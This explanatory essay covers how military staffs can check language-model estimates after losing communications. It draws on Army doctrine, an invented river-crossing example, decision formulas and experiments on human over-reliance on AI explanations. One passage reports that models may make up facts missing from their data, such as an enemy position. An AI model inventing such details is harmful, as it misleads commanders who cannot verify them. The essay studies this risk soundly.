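# Checking language-model estimates when military units lose communications

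## What a unit can no longer check when its links fail

A military staff is the group of officers and soldiers who analyse the situation and recommend what the commander should do. Each section of the staff (intelligence, operations, logistics and so on) keeps an estimate, which is its assessment of the situation and what follows from it, and updates it throughout the operation. Armed forces are now looking at language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to help with this work. The large models run in distant data centres, so a unit that loses its communications cannot reach them. It can still use a smaller model on a computer it carries, but it cannot reach the databases, intelligence feeds and analysts that its staff would ordinarily use to check the answers.

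Checking, or verification, here means testing a claim against evidence, calculation or observation, not judging whether it sounds right. Evidence is material, such as a patrol report or a page in a manual, that exists independently of the model's answer and bears on whether that answer is true. An explanation is the model's stated reasons for its answer. When the links fail, a unit loses access to most of the evidence but still has the model's explanation. Researchers do not appear to have tested how working military staffs act in this situation, so most claims about it rest on theory, experiments on other people, tests of models, doctrine, and reports of exercises and accidents.

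### Who checks an estimate, and against what

The U.S. Army calls the product a running estimate. It has to show whether the current operation is going as the commander intended and whether the force can support the operations planned next. *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 2* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), written by four members of the Army's Mission Command Training Program, lists its contents as facts and assumptions, the state of friendly units two levels down, the enemy's activities and capabilities, civil considerations, and conclusions and recommendations with the risk attached to each.

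They complain that staffs give commanders raw data and leave out the conclusions. They compare the estimate to a sum. If the facts are 2, 4 and 3, the commander needs to hear 9, but the staff must be able to produce the 2, 4 and 3 when asked so that others can verify the working. A language model fits the first half of this advice very well, since it will give a clear conclusion on almost any question. It will also supply supporting details on request, but only evidence can show whether those details came from a real source.

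The intelligence section leads on questions about the enemy, and the rest of the staff contributes what it knows, such as engineers on bridges and logisticians on fuel. Under the U.S. Army's *ATP 2-01.3* (2021), its manual on preparing intelligence for an operation, the staff first defines the environment, then describes how terrain and weather affect each side, evaluates the enemy force, and finally works out what that force might do. The staff uses the results in the running estimate. Where information is missing, the staff makes an assumption, and it must make sure the commander knows which parts are assumed.

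Much of the material for checking an estimate comes from outside the unit. The manual uses "holdings" for data files and databases that a command has, that its higher headquarters has, or that the command can otherwise access. While the network works, a unit has little reason to distinguish a file on its own disk from one at division, but when the link drops, it loses access to the file at division. Losing contact with people matters as much as losing files. When the enemy is new or little known, the U.S. Army expects the intelligence staff to rely heavily on evaluations that higher headquarters and other intelligence agencies have already made.

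Soldiers use the term reach-back for getting data, analysis or advice from organisations that stay behind the forward units. David Wiltse, chief data and artificial intelligence officer at U.S. European Command, said in Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* that in eight to ten months the command went from about three authoritative data sources for its picture of the theatre to about 200 live ones. Most of the data it needs comes from intelligence agencies, the armed services or Pentagon-wide systems. If a headquarters of that size depends on others for most of its data, a battalion of several hundred soldiers must too.

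Analysts are even scarcer. *Fighting for Intelligence in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Appelhans, Liesmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that only five of the Army's eleven active divisions have a battalion for intelligence and electronic warfare, and that most combat brigades lack the analysts to process what their own drones and sensors collect. In one exercise, the 101st Airborne Division had such a battalion, but its drones still produced more than its analysts could handle. Appelhans commands the Army's intelligence school, and the article argues for a new unit design that the school drew up, which gives him a reason to emphasize shortages. But the after-action review of that exercise did record too few analysts. When a battalion, which sits below the brigade, loses its link, it also loses access to analysts who were never on its own staff.

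### How the links go

The simplest cause is jamming. A transmitter floods a radio's frequencies with noise, and the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. In *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, Jacob Wentz describes both sides in Ukraine jamming each other, often cutting off front-line units from their headquarters. Russian forces have also jammed satellite navigation across whole areas, which can make a unit lose track of its own drones and vehicles even where its radios still work.

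A link can also fail at the other end. An enemy can find command posts by their antennas, generators, many vehicles and transmissions. Ukrainian strikes on Russian headquarters at Chornobaivka showed how quickly such a post could be found and destroyed. A battalion that loses its higher headquarters this way may have working radios but no one to contact. Losing the analysts has much the same effect as losing the radio. Appelhans and colleagues write that when a July 2025 exercise for the 101st Airborne Division degraded or notionally destroyed the cells that process and pass on intelligence, intelligence support was severely disrupted and critical decisions came late. They expect worse from China, which has invested in electronic warfare and anti-satellite weapons, can cut undersea cables, and has enough short-range ballistic missiles to put division and corps command posts at extreme risk.

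The U.S. military has little recent experience of losing its links. For two decades its opponents, mostly in the Middle East, could not disrupt its main communications, according to Defense One's July 2026 article *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running*. The article also suggests, based on Ukraine's experience, that an enemy with good electronic warfare would target cloud connections first.

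Terrain can cut radio links without any enemy action. Most short-range military radios need a nearly direct line of sight between antennas. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) puts the horizon from a height of 30 feet at 7.2 miles, or nearly 12 km, and radio waves bend only slightly past that. A ridge, a forest or a town shortens the range. Satellite and long-range shortwave radio avoid this problem, but an enemy can jam them too.

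Sometimes a commander cuts the unit's link by ordering radio silence, because transmissions reveal its position and could draw an artillery strike. Unlike a jammed unit, a silent one can usually still listen, since receiving gives away almost nothing. The commander can also break the silence to check a claim if the answer is worth the risk that the enemy locates the transmitter.

Writers group these conditions under the acronym DDIL but disagree on what the letters stand for. Appelhans and colleagues expand it as "denied, degraded, intermittent, and limited", while CSIS uses "disconnected" and "disrupted" for the first two. The distinction that matters for checking an estimate is between a disconnected unit, which has no link to higher headquarters, and a degraded one, whose link is slow, intermittent or narrow.

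Suppose a poor link carries 2,400 bits a second. A 200-character message takes less than a second to send, while a five-megabyte photograph takes more than four and a half hours, assuming the link holds that long. A unit on such a link can ask where an enemy regiment is and get back a map reference and a time. But it cannot fetch the imagery behind that reference, and it will struggle to have an analyst go through the reasoning line by line.

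A battalion that loses its link to higher headquarters may still reach its own companies and the unit next to it. The trainers in Small Wars Journal advise units that lack the Army's higher-level tactical network, or lack it on the move, to be ready to pass running estimates in analog form. In July 2026 Defense One reported that the Marine Corps would evaluate software from a company named Ditto that joins radios, phones and drones into a local network, so that data and AI tools keep working without the cloud. Such a network lets a staff compare information with everyone on it, but it adds no outside source. If the whole group copied the same outdated report before the link failed, their agreement proves very little.

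### What a local model is

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fairly short program. The program turns text into numbers, combines them with the parameters to work out which word is likely to come next, then adds that word and repeats the process. Training sets the parameters and takes enormous amounts of text and computing power in a data centre. Using the trained model, which engineers call inference, takes far less. The parameters are stored in a file that someone can copy to a laptop or a small server in a vehicle, where the model runs as a local model and needs electricity but no network.

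To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to keep the model's parameters in its working memory, which limits the size of model a laptop can run. A model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 16 gigabytes. The large cloud models need many specialised processors working together, which is more practical in a building with its own power supply than in the back of a truck. The unit therefore gets a smaller model. CSIS adds that a small model can be built for one field of work, while a general-purpose cloud model has to serve millions of people at once.

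Quantization lets a larger model fit in the same memory by storing its parameters at lower precision. A parameter stored in four bits instead of sixteen can take only 16 different values rather than 65,536. The software rounds each parameter to the nearest of those 16 values, using a scaling factor for each small group of parameters to suit their size. The 8-billion-parameter model then takes up about 4 gigabytes instead of 16, plus a little for the scaling factors. Much like a map that gives heights to the nearest ten metres, the rounded model is slightly wrong nearly everywhere but good enough for many purposes. The loss of accuracy depends on the model and the task.

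The case for accepting these compromises is mostly about communications. Dan Tadross of Scale AI, which sells such systems to the Pentagon, told Nextgov that against an enemy with advanced electronic warfare he would not be able to radio back to the mainland or even to a forward post, and that a smaller model on a laptop could still speed up planning. Johansson and Riihonen, who do not sell a local system, raise a similar concern in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025). They found commercial cloud models usable for summarising and drafting military text, but had "severe concern" about access and operational security.

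A unit with a local model normally also has a carried library, which is the set of manuals, maps, reports and data it copied to its machines before the link went down. The library is usually too big for the model to read in full for each question, so software searches it for relevant passages and gives those to the model to answer from. This step is called retrieval.

The library and the model's parameters are stored on the same disk, but only the library counts as evidence, because an officer can open the manual at the right page and read it without the model's help. Nobody can inspect a parameter and find out which document it came from. Both have a cutoff date, which is the end of training for the parameters and the date of the last copy for the library.

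### The river crossing

In an invented example, a battalion has had no link to higher headquarters for 36 hours. It is 23:00, and dawn is at 05:00. The intelligence officer asks the local model whether an enemy motorized regiment can reach a river crossing by dawn. The model's answer is yes, with these reasons: a regiment of this type marches at 15 km/h at night; the regiment is 60 km away, so the march takes four hours; the bridge at the crossing was intact last week; and the enemy intends to cross.

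A language model's estimate contains five kinds of claim, and a staff would normally check each kind in a different place. The estimate presents them all as one argument, with equal confidence in every sentence.

| Kind of claim | In the model's answer | Normal check, lost with the link | Check that survives | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference fact | The regiment marches at 15 km/h at night | Up-to-date data on this enemy from higher headquarters | The manual in the carried library | Small |
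| Dated fact | The bridge was intact last week | New imagery; other units' engineer reports | The original report and its date; a patrol, if one can get there | Small for last week, large for tonight |
| Live fact | The regiment is 60 km away | Live feeds; the picture held at higher headquarters | Whatever the battalion's own scouts, drones and neighbours can see | Nearly total |
| Calculation | 60 km at 15 km/h takes 4 hours | A second staff repeating the sum | Pencil and paper; a printed movement table | None |
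| Judgement | The enemy intends to cross | Specialist analysts; higher headquarters' evaluation of the enemy | Argument within the staff; enemy doctrine in the library | Large |

The last column covers verification capacity, the share of errors a staff could catch with the sources, skills and time it has. These losses follow from what each check needs to work. Nobody seems to have measured them in an exercise.

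The staff can check this calculation without outside information. The U.S. Army's staff guide has a printed table of march times that gives 240 minutes for 60 km at 15 km/h, and even a tired lieutenant can get the same result with a pencil. If the model had written three hours, the staff could catch the mistake as easily on their second night without a link as they could with one.

A unit can check the march rate almost as reliably, provided someone copied the right manual. The same guide lists planning speeds for enemy vehicles at night as a maximum of 20 km/h and an average of 10 km/h off the road. The model's 15 km/h is halfway between and defensible, but an officer who looks it up will see that it is a choice. The guide also describes its Soviet-style planning figures as historical and as a starting point, and advises units to study the particular enemy in front of them. A staff can therefore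 confirm offline that the model's rate is consistent with the guide, but people at higher headquarters might have known whether the guide's figures fit this regiment.

The answer also depends on the march rate. The guide allows a reinforced motorized rifle regiment one to two hours to form its march column, a step the model left out. With that time added, the head of the column arrives between 03:00 and 04:00 at 20 km/h, between 04:00 and 05:00 at 15 km/h, and between 06:00 and 07:00 at 10 km/h. The arithmetic is correct at all three rates, but at 10 km/h the regiment misses dawn. Checking the model's sum, the easiest check to make, would not have revealed the missing step or the effect of the rate.

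The staff can check what was reported about the bridge last week, but not its condition tonight, which is what the commander needs to know. They can find last week's report in the library and confirm that it concerns the right bridge and that the model has not garbled it. Since then, however, someone may have blown up the bridge, repaired it or put a pontoon beside it. If the model leaves "last week" out of its answer, the sentence will look neater, but it will make a claim about the present that the staff cannot check.

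Intention is hard to verify even with every link working, because the evidence is always indirect. When its links fail, the battalion loses access to other people's knowledge, such as that of an analyst who has followed this regiment for a year, or a report from a source the battalion has never heard of. Its staff can still debate the estimate. The U.S. Army tells staffs to develop every valid course of action open to the enemy, because missing one invites surprise, and to ask whether each is feasible and consistent with the enemy's doctrine. Three officers with a map can do that without a radio. They may notice that the regiment could equally hold its ground, or cross 20 km upstream while making a show of force here. Considering these alternatives is enough to expose an unsupported judgement, but not to establish which of the three courses the enemy has chosen.

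The battalion has almost no means left to check the regiment's position. The last report is at least 36 hours old. Enemy soldiers could cover 60 km in 20 hours on foot, at the guide's 3 km/h, or in six hours in vehicles, at the slow off-road night speed. The regiment could be where the model estimated, already at the river, or gone, and the battalion cannot see far enough to find out. The smallest class of military drone, which is hand-launched and weighs up to 20 pounds, works within the operator's line of sight. A Ukrainian officer told Appelhans and colleagues about drones that fly well past the front, land on a building and watch a road from there. One of these would help if the battalion had put it out earlier and could still receive its signal. A patrol at the crossing can report that the enemy has arrived, but by then the estimate is no longer useful.

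The model has no better information than the staff. Unless someone enters a new sighting, its "60 km away" either repeats the old report without the date or is made up. Defense One notes that Anthropic, one of the large AI developers, has objected to battlefield use partly because models may make up what is missing from their data. The four-hour march depends on the 60 km figure. At 15 km/h, a 30 km error in the position shifts the arrival by two hours, a third of the remaining night.

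This is also where a degraded link differs most from no link at all. If the battalion can send one short message, it is better used to ask when and where anyone last saw the regiment than to check the march rate or the arithmetic. The question and the reply each take one line of text.

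## Theory: why people stop checking, and what an explanation can add

At 23:00 the battalion at the river can still check several of the model's claims, but its officers are on their second night without a link and may skip the checks because each one takes time. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to check by weighing effort against reward, often without noticing. On this account, a skipped check need not come from laziness or blind faith in machines.

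A person who gets an answer from an AI can accept it, verify it, or ignore it and do the task alone. People tend to choose whichever strategy seems to give the best chance of being right for the effort it takes. This account was developed to explain why, in most experiments, explanations did not reduce over-reliance (accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong), as researchers had expected. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that checking the explanation in those experiments was about as much work as the task itself. For example, someone guessing the calories in a photograph of a meal has to judge what the food is and how much there is, and someone checking an AI's figures for each ingredient has to do much the same. If so, explanations should help more when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check, and people should check more when the reward for a right answer is larger. Vasconcelos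 and colleagues' experiments with mazes supported these predictions, but participants could see the whole maze on the screen, whereas someone checking an estimate about an enemy regiment can't see the whole regiment.

### A rule for when checking pays

A short formula captures the main parts of this choice. Let p be the staff's belief that the estimate is right, and L the loss if the commander acts on a wrong one. Accepting the estimate without a check then has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. A check costs c, in time, effort or exposure to the enemy, and has a chance d of catching an error if there is one. The errors it misses still cause the loss, so checking has an expected cost of c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L. Checking therefore beats blind acceptance when

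(1 − p)dL > c

The left side is the loss that the check is expected to prevent. The chance d is the staff's verification capacity, applied to a single estimate. The staff can also set the model's answer aside and work by hand, with a total expected loss k that includes both their labour and the risk of their own error. The best of the three options (using the answer unchecked, checking it, or working by hand) is the one with the lowest total expected loss.

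The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the staff is 90% sure the estimate is right, and that it loses 100 points if it acts on a wrong estimate and 5 points if it does the work by hand.

| | Connected | Cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a check catches an error (d) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cost of the check (c) | 2 | 5 |
| Expected cost of accepting | 10 | 10 |
| Expected cost of checking | 4 | 13 |
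| Expected cost of working by hand | 5 | 5 |

Checking is the best choice when the link is up. When the link is down, checking takes more effort and catches less, so the staff would give up 5 points to prevent an expected loss of 2. That makes checking worse than doing nothing, and working by hand is best.

The formula assumes that a caught error does no further harm, but in practice the staff would still need an answer. If they work it out by hand after each catch, the total for checking becomes 4.4 when the unit is connected and 13.1 when it is cut off, which changes neither ranking. The formula also assumes that a check never rejects a correct answer.

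Keeping k at 5 after the link fails is more doubtful. That value suits the march calculation but not the regiment's position, which the battalion has no information to work out. If k rose above 10, the staff would do best to accept the estimate, even though it would be no more reliable and would still be wrong one time in ten. Researchers usually judge reliance by its outcome, so they would count each of those errors as over-reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) favors judging whether relying on the AI was the better strategy given what the person knew, since nobody can know the outcome beforehand.

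A single value of d also hides large differences between claims. For the cut-off battalion, the true value is close to 1 for the march calculation and close to zero for the regiment's position. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about models that check scientific answers. In one of its tasks, a stretch of DNA can pass several quick tests of whether it could code for a protein and fail only on a longer scan. Similarly, an estimate can pass a check of its arithmetic and fail a check of the regiment's position.

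Checking text usually costs far more than producing it. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), language models wrote misinformation articles and an AI agent fact-checked them. With the cheapest models, an article cost about 0.1 cents to write and more than 20 cents to check. These are computing costs, so we can infer little from them about how much time officers would spend checking. But web searches made up roughly two-thirds of the average cost of checking, and a disconnected unit cannot run them.

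A weak check can also mislead a staff about the model. Out of 100 estimates, 10 are wrong. The connected staff catches 8 of them, and the cut-off staff, if it keeps checking, catches 2. Officers who do not allow for the weaker checks will see that they are catching three-quarters fewer errors and may conclude that the model is doing well. If they believe they still catch 80% of errors, they will infer from 2 catches that only 2.5 estimates in 100 are wrong. Working by hand then looks like a waste of effort, because accepting the estimates appears to lose only 2.5 points when it actually loses 10.

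### What a convincing explanation is worth

How much a convincing explanation should raise the staff's belief in the model's answer depends on how often wrong answers come with equally convincing explanations. Suppose 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones come with a convincing explanation. Of 1,000 estimates, 900 are right, and 810 of those have convincing explanations. The other 100 are wrong, and 60 of those have convincing explanations. So 60 of the 870 convincingly explained estimates are wrong. Belief in such an estimate should rise from 0.9 to about 0.93, and the expected loss from accepting it should fall from 10 to 6.9, which is still worse than the 5 for working by hand.

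An officer who assumes that only 20% of wrong answers sound convincing will count 20 wrong estimates among the 830 that sound convincing. That officer's belief that the estimate is right rises to 0.976, the expected loss from accepting it seems to be only 2.4, and the staff acts on it. The two officers have read the same explanation and differ only in their guess about explanations they have not seen. With these numbers, accepting is better only when belief exceeds 0.95, which requires that fewer than about 43% of wrong answers sound convincing. Language models write fluent reasons for both right and wrong answers, so a staff would need evidence before assuming a figure that low. It could collect this evidence while still connected, by having officers read explanations for past questions whose answers are known.

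An officer who reads the explanation correctly gains nothing from it here, because the staff should work by hand whether or not the explanation is convincing. The overconfident officer does worse with an explanation than without one. Accepting the 870 convincing estimates and working the other 130 by hand loses an average of 6.65 points per estimate, compared with 5 for working them all by hand. Even with a working link, this officer would stop checking, because accepting would seem to lose 2.41 points and checking 2.48.

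A poor explanation is also weak evidence that an estimate is wrong. Of the 130 estimates without a convincing explanation, 90 are right. A poor explanation is a good reason to work out the answer by hand, but not to believe the opposite of the model's estimate.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a general form of this reasoning. How much a signal should change a belief depends on the ratio between the chances of seeing it under each possibility, which is 90 to 60, or 1.5, in the example. If the chances are equal, the signal is neutral and should not change any belief. An explanation that accompanies right and wrong answers equally often is therefore neutral, however well the model writes it.

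### Cheap talk and disclosure

Economists have long studied how far to believe an adviser whose statements nobody can check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call the message cheap talk because sending it does not itself change either party's payoff and the receiver cannot verify it. If the sender prefers a somewhat different action from the one that suits the receiver, the receiver cannot trust precise statements, so the sender can in effect only report a range in which the truth lies.

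*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses this model to test the honesty of language-model advisers, works out the ranges for different degrees of bias. Suppose the enemy threat is rated from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and a human intelligence officer always wants the commander to treat it as 12 points higher than it is. The officer then has at most two believable messages, "below 26" and "above 26". The commander responds to each with the middle of its range, 13 or 63. If the true level is 26, the officer would like a response of 38, which is equally far from 13 and 63, so the officer has no preference between the messages. At any lower level the officer prefers the first message, and at any higher level the second. With a bias of only 1 point, the officer could send seven different messages and be believed. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that a sender who shares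 the receiver's interests can reveal everything, while one with directly opposed interests reveals nothing useful.

Senders have more reason to disclose what they know when receivers can verify their reports. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom studied sellers who can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose a seller states that a box holds at least six apples. A sensible buyer concludes it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. Since buyers assume the worst about anything left out, the seller does best to disclose everything. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check on a scale, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to test. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, places cheap talk and verifiable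 disclosure at the two ends of a range. In between, the sender can lie but faces a consequence, such as the risk of a penalty after an audit.

Losing the link moves parts of an estimate from one end of this range towards the other. The statement "the regiment is 60 km away" is like the weight of the diamond when there is a live feed, but closer to the doctor's boast when there isn't, even though the wording is the same.

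The comparison fails because a language model is not a self-interested sender. *Truthful AI Advisors* defends modelling the advice as cheap talk because models usually advise after seeing the relevant input and cannot bind themselves to a reporting policy that outsiders have verified. Both points are true, but neither gives a model a motive. Training might make a model favour answers that users like, which could act much like a sender's bias. But the staff could not work out the direction or size of that tendency from the model's interests, as they might with an ambitious officer.

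These theories also assume that the sender knows the truth, but the local model can only estimate where the regiment is. Shared interests therefore do not help in the way the theories suggest. An officer may reason that the model has no motive to deceive, but this rules out only lying, and error is more likely.

The staff cannot interpret an omission as a buyer would, either. A seller who leaves out a fact is probably hiding bad news, but a model may leave out the date of the bridge report for reasons unrelated to the date. Milgrom's result also requires that the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding something. Treating an undated report as old is still prudent, but as a precaution rather than an inference from the model's behaviour. The threat of an audit does not work as it does in Kartik's model, where the sender expects an audit and adjusts. Catching errors does not change the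 parameters on the battalion's laptop, so tomorrow's estimates will be no more careful unless someone changes the instructions or the data.

### Explanations a reader can verify

Fok and Weld apply a similar test to explanations from AI systems, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. In their main example, an AI reports that a maze has a way out. A person can only trust the report or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Computer scientists call this kind of help a certificate. For example, colouring a complicated map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match can take a very long time, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each border once.

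Most explanations do not let the reader verify a model's answer. A model that judges a film review to be positive may highlight the words that influenced it, but those words can all be positive even when the review as a whole is negative. Highlighting works much better for a question such as where Albert Einstein was born, because the reader can check the answer against the sentence that names the town, provided the text comes from a trusted source. A passage retrieved from the library the unit carries can be used to check the march rate in the same way.

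Some certificates work in only one direction. If a proposed path crosses a wall, the reader knows that path is bad, but the maze may still have another way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect a path to one of them not to help much, because the reader needs to see the shortest path to each. Estimating what the enemy will do is more like finding the nearest exit. Good reasons why the regiment might cross here do not show that it is less likely to cross 20 km upstream. Even a full comparison cannot establish where it will cross if the enemy commander has not yet decided.

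Fok and Weld also distinguish verifiability from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the way the AI reached its answer. The model may have produced "four hours" without dividing 60 by 15, but the officer can still do the division, and that is enough for a single decision.

They connect their argument to older research on group problem-solving. For one member to show the others that an answer is correct, the group needs a shared system, such as arithmetic, and enough information to reach the answer within it. Members who could not find the answer must be able to recognise that it is correct, and the member who found it needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Of these conditions, a disconnected battalion is most likely to lack enough information.

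Their review of earlier experiments fits the theory, though they themselves judged which explanations allowed verification.

### How an explanation can improve the check itself

So far, the convincing explanation has changed only p, the staff's belief. It can also raise d, the chance of catching an error, which is the best reason to ask the model for one. A bare "yes, by dawn" gives an officer little to examine. If the explanation lists its steps, an officer who has planned road marches will notice a missing one, such as the time to form the march column, without opening a manual. The steps may also contradict each other, for example if the bridge is listed as intact but the estimate includes time to build a pontoon.

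For the cut-off staff, a higher d is not enough by itself, because if a check still takes 5 points, even a perfect one only ties with working by hand. An explanation that sets out its steps can also make the check easier. If it cuts the check to 1 point and raises d to 0.7, checking comes to 4 points in all, the same as for the connected staff, and is the best choice again. When a check takes 1 point, checking is the best choice only if d is above 0.6.

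Fok and Weld accept that explanations sometimes expose a serious flaw, as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung. They think this is rare, because an AI can be wrong for a believable reason. It can also be right for a bad reason. A reader who spots the flaw may then reject a correct answer or have to solve the problem from scratch.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, disagree with them on more general grounds. They measure an explanation by how much it improves a decision. They start with an ideal reasoner who has all of the model's inputs and its answer, and knows how these relate to the truth. An explanation computed from the inputs and the answer cannot help this reasoner. The proof uses a theorem by David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal cannot add information about the world. People can still benefit,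 because they do not extract everything from the inputs. A tired officer with forty pages of reports may find the one sighting that matters because the explanation mentions it.

An explanation can therefore be useful without verifying anything, if it helps people make better use of what they have. According to Guo and colleagues, even a general notice that the model is often wrong might do this. This holds for a staff that still has its evidence, but when most of the evidence is gone, an explanation has less to draw attention to. One of their examples uses hospital records to study the decision to order a biopsy. The patient's data, including chest X-rays, improved an ideal reasoner's score by about a quarter over knowing only how common the disease was. Explanations without those data, such as highlighted features or similar past cases, improved it much less. A disconnected staff is more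 like a doctor who has the explanation but not the X-ray, although written reasons might carry more or less information than the kinds of explanation tested there.

The officers already know most of what remains. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) values information by how much it could improve a decision beyond what the person has already used. By that standard, an explanation that repeats an officer's own knowledge adds nothing new to the estimate, though it gives the officer a chance to spot a mismatch. A match is reassuring only if the officer's knowledge and the model's explanation come from independent sources. If the officer learned the regiment's march rate from a manual that was also in the model's training data, both could be wrong about this regiment for the same reason.

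## Experiments on people given explanations, evidence or both

In five experiments with 731 people recruited online, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account of why people skip checks. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that usually suggested the wrong exit one time in five. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a line drawn from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the line passed through a wall.

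The drawn path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In 50 by 50 mazes, which are much harder to solve alone, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw only the suggestion. The researchers had also expected an effect in the 25 by 25 mazes, so the task apparently has to be quite hard before this kind of explanation helps.

When the path was written as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong exits than when it was drawn, and about as many as when they had no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the drawn path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. Over-reliance also fell when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. In the last experiment, people could give up part of their pay to get an explanation, and they gave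 up more when the maze was harder and when the path was drawn rather than written.

A language model's usual explanation is more like the written directions than the drawn path, because the officer has to match each sentence to the map. The battalion at the river could instead ask for the regiment's march as a table, with one row for each leg. That format should help with the parts of the estimate that the staff can compare with a road map or a march table. The drawn path would be harder to imitate, because it required software that had the locations of the walls. The local model has no information on where the regiment is, so it can't mark where its own estimate goes wrong.

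### Explanations compared with passages and links

A passage from a reliable source lets people check a factual claim, much as the maze's walls let them check a route. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared such passages with a model's explanations. Eighty crowdworkers, people who do short online tasks for pay, each judged 20 claims as true or false. Other crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers.

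The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs for each claim, and the third instead saw an explanation that GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, had written from those paragraphs. The fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation, and the fifth saw two explanations, one for the claim and one against it. The single explanations were right about 78% of the claims.

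Overall, explanations seemed to help people about as much as the paragraphs did, in less time. People were right 74% of the time with an explanation, 73% with the paragraphs and 59% with neither. They took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half minutes with the paragraphs. However, the results differed greatly between claims the model got right and those it got wrong.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with a similar design. In it, 308 American adults each answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a fictional AI assistant's answer, shown alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with links to three web pages, or with both. Each participant saw each of these four versions twice, once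 with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

The table gives the share of judgments that were correct. "Evidence" means the Wikipedia paragraphs for the claims and the links for the questions.

| What people saw | Wikipedia claims, model right | Wikipedia claims, model wrong | Yes-or-no questions, model right | Yes-or-no questions, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 61% | 49% | 67% | 22% |
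| Explanation only | 87% | 35% | 78% | 17% |
| Evidence only | 79% | 54% | 73% | 32% |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 80% | 23% |

A disconnected staff is closest to the "explanation only" row. In both experiments, when the model was wrong, people given only an explanation were the least accurate, and people given evidence without an explanation were the most accurate. Accuracy levels cannot be compared between the experiments because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong on their own.

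In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people given only an explanation rejected 13% of the model's right answers and accepted 65% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 claims, they rejected about 10 right answers and caught about 8 wrong ones. Although they rejected a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, they would have done slightly better by accepting every answer, since the model alone was right 78% of the time and they were right 74% of the time.

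People without the passages most often caught a wrong explanation by noticing that it contradicted itself, which accounted for 41% of their catches. People who also had the passages mostly used those. Contradictions also helped people in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one. For example, one explanation said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. A staff can still look for contradictions after losing its communications link. But the models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and if a newer model contradicts itself less often, readers would have fewer clues to the errors it still makes.

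Showing people arguments on both sides instead of a single explanation raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where the single explanation was right. If the model is right 78% of the time, people would avoid about 5 errors per 100 claims and make about 11 new ones. Showing both sides reduces total errors only when the model is wrong on more than about 40% of claims.

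Si and colleagues also found that, for about a fifth of the claims, the ten paragraphs did not contain all the evidence needed. On those claims the explanations were right 68% of the time, compared with 80% on the others, and the participants were less accurate too. The battalion's carried library could fail in the same way. If nobody copied the report needed to answer a question, the model has less to answer from and the staff has less to check the answer against. So a staff that measures how many errors it catches on well-documented questions will overestimate how many it would catch on the others.

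### Links that few people opened

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Without source links, an explanation raised acceptance from 67% to 78% for right answers and from 78% to 83% for wrong ones. People also became more confident in both cases. The share who wanted to ask the assistant a follow-up question fell from 71% to 28% for right answers and from 65% to 28% for wrong ones. When communications are degraded, an explanation that satisfies officers could stop them from thinking of the question most worth sending.

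Links alone worked better, raising acceptance of right answers from 67% to 73% and lowering acceptance of wrong ones from 78% to 68%. Adding an explanation to the links raised acceptance of wrong answers back to 77%.

Yet people opened the links in only 22% to 28% of cases, depending on the version, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a link gave the correct answer only 37% of the time, even though the pages were real and mostly accurate. Those who had links but didn't open them were correct 24% of the time. Since people chose whether to click, those who did may simply have been more careful.

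Links also made people more confident, and some participants wrote that a response with sources seemed more credible. When communications are lost, a local model can still print the title of a report held at division, even though nobody in the battalion can open it. An officer who treats that title as support is doing what many of Kim and colleagues' participants did when they relied on links without opening them, but the officer has no way to check the source.

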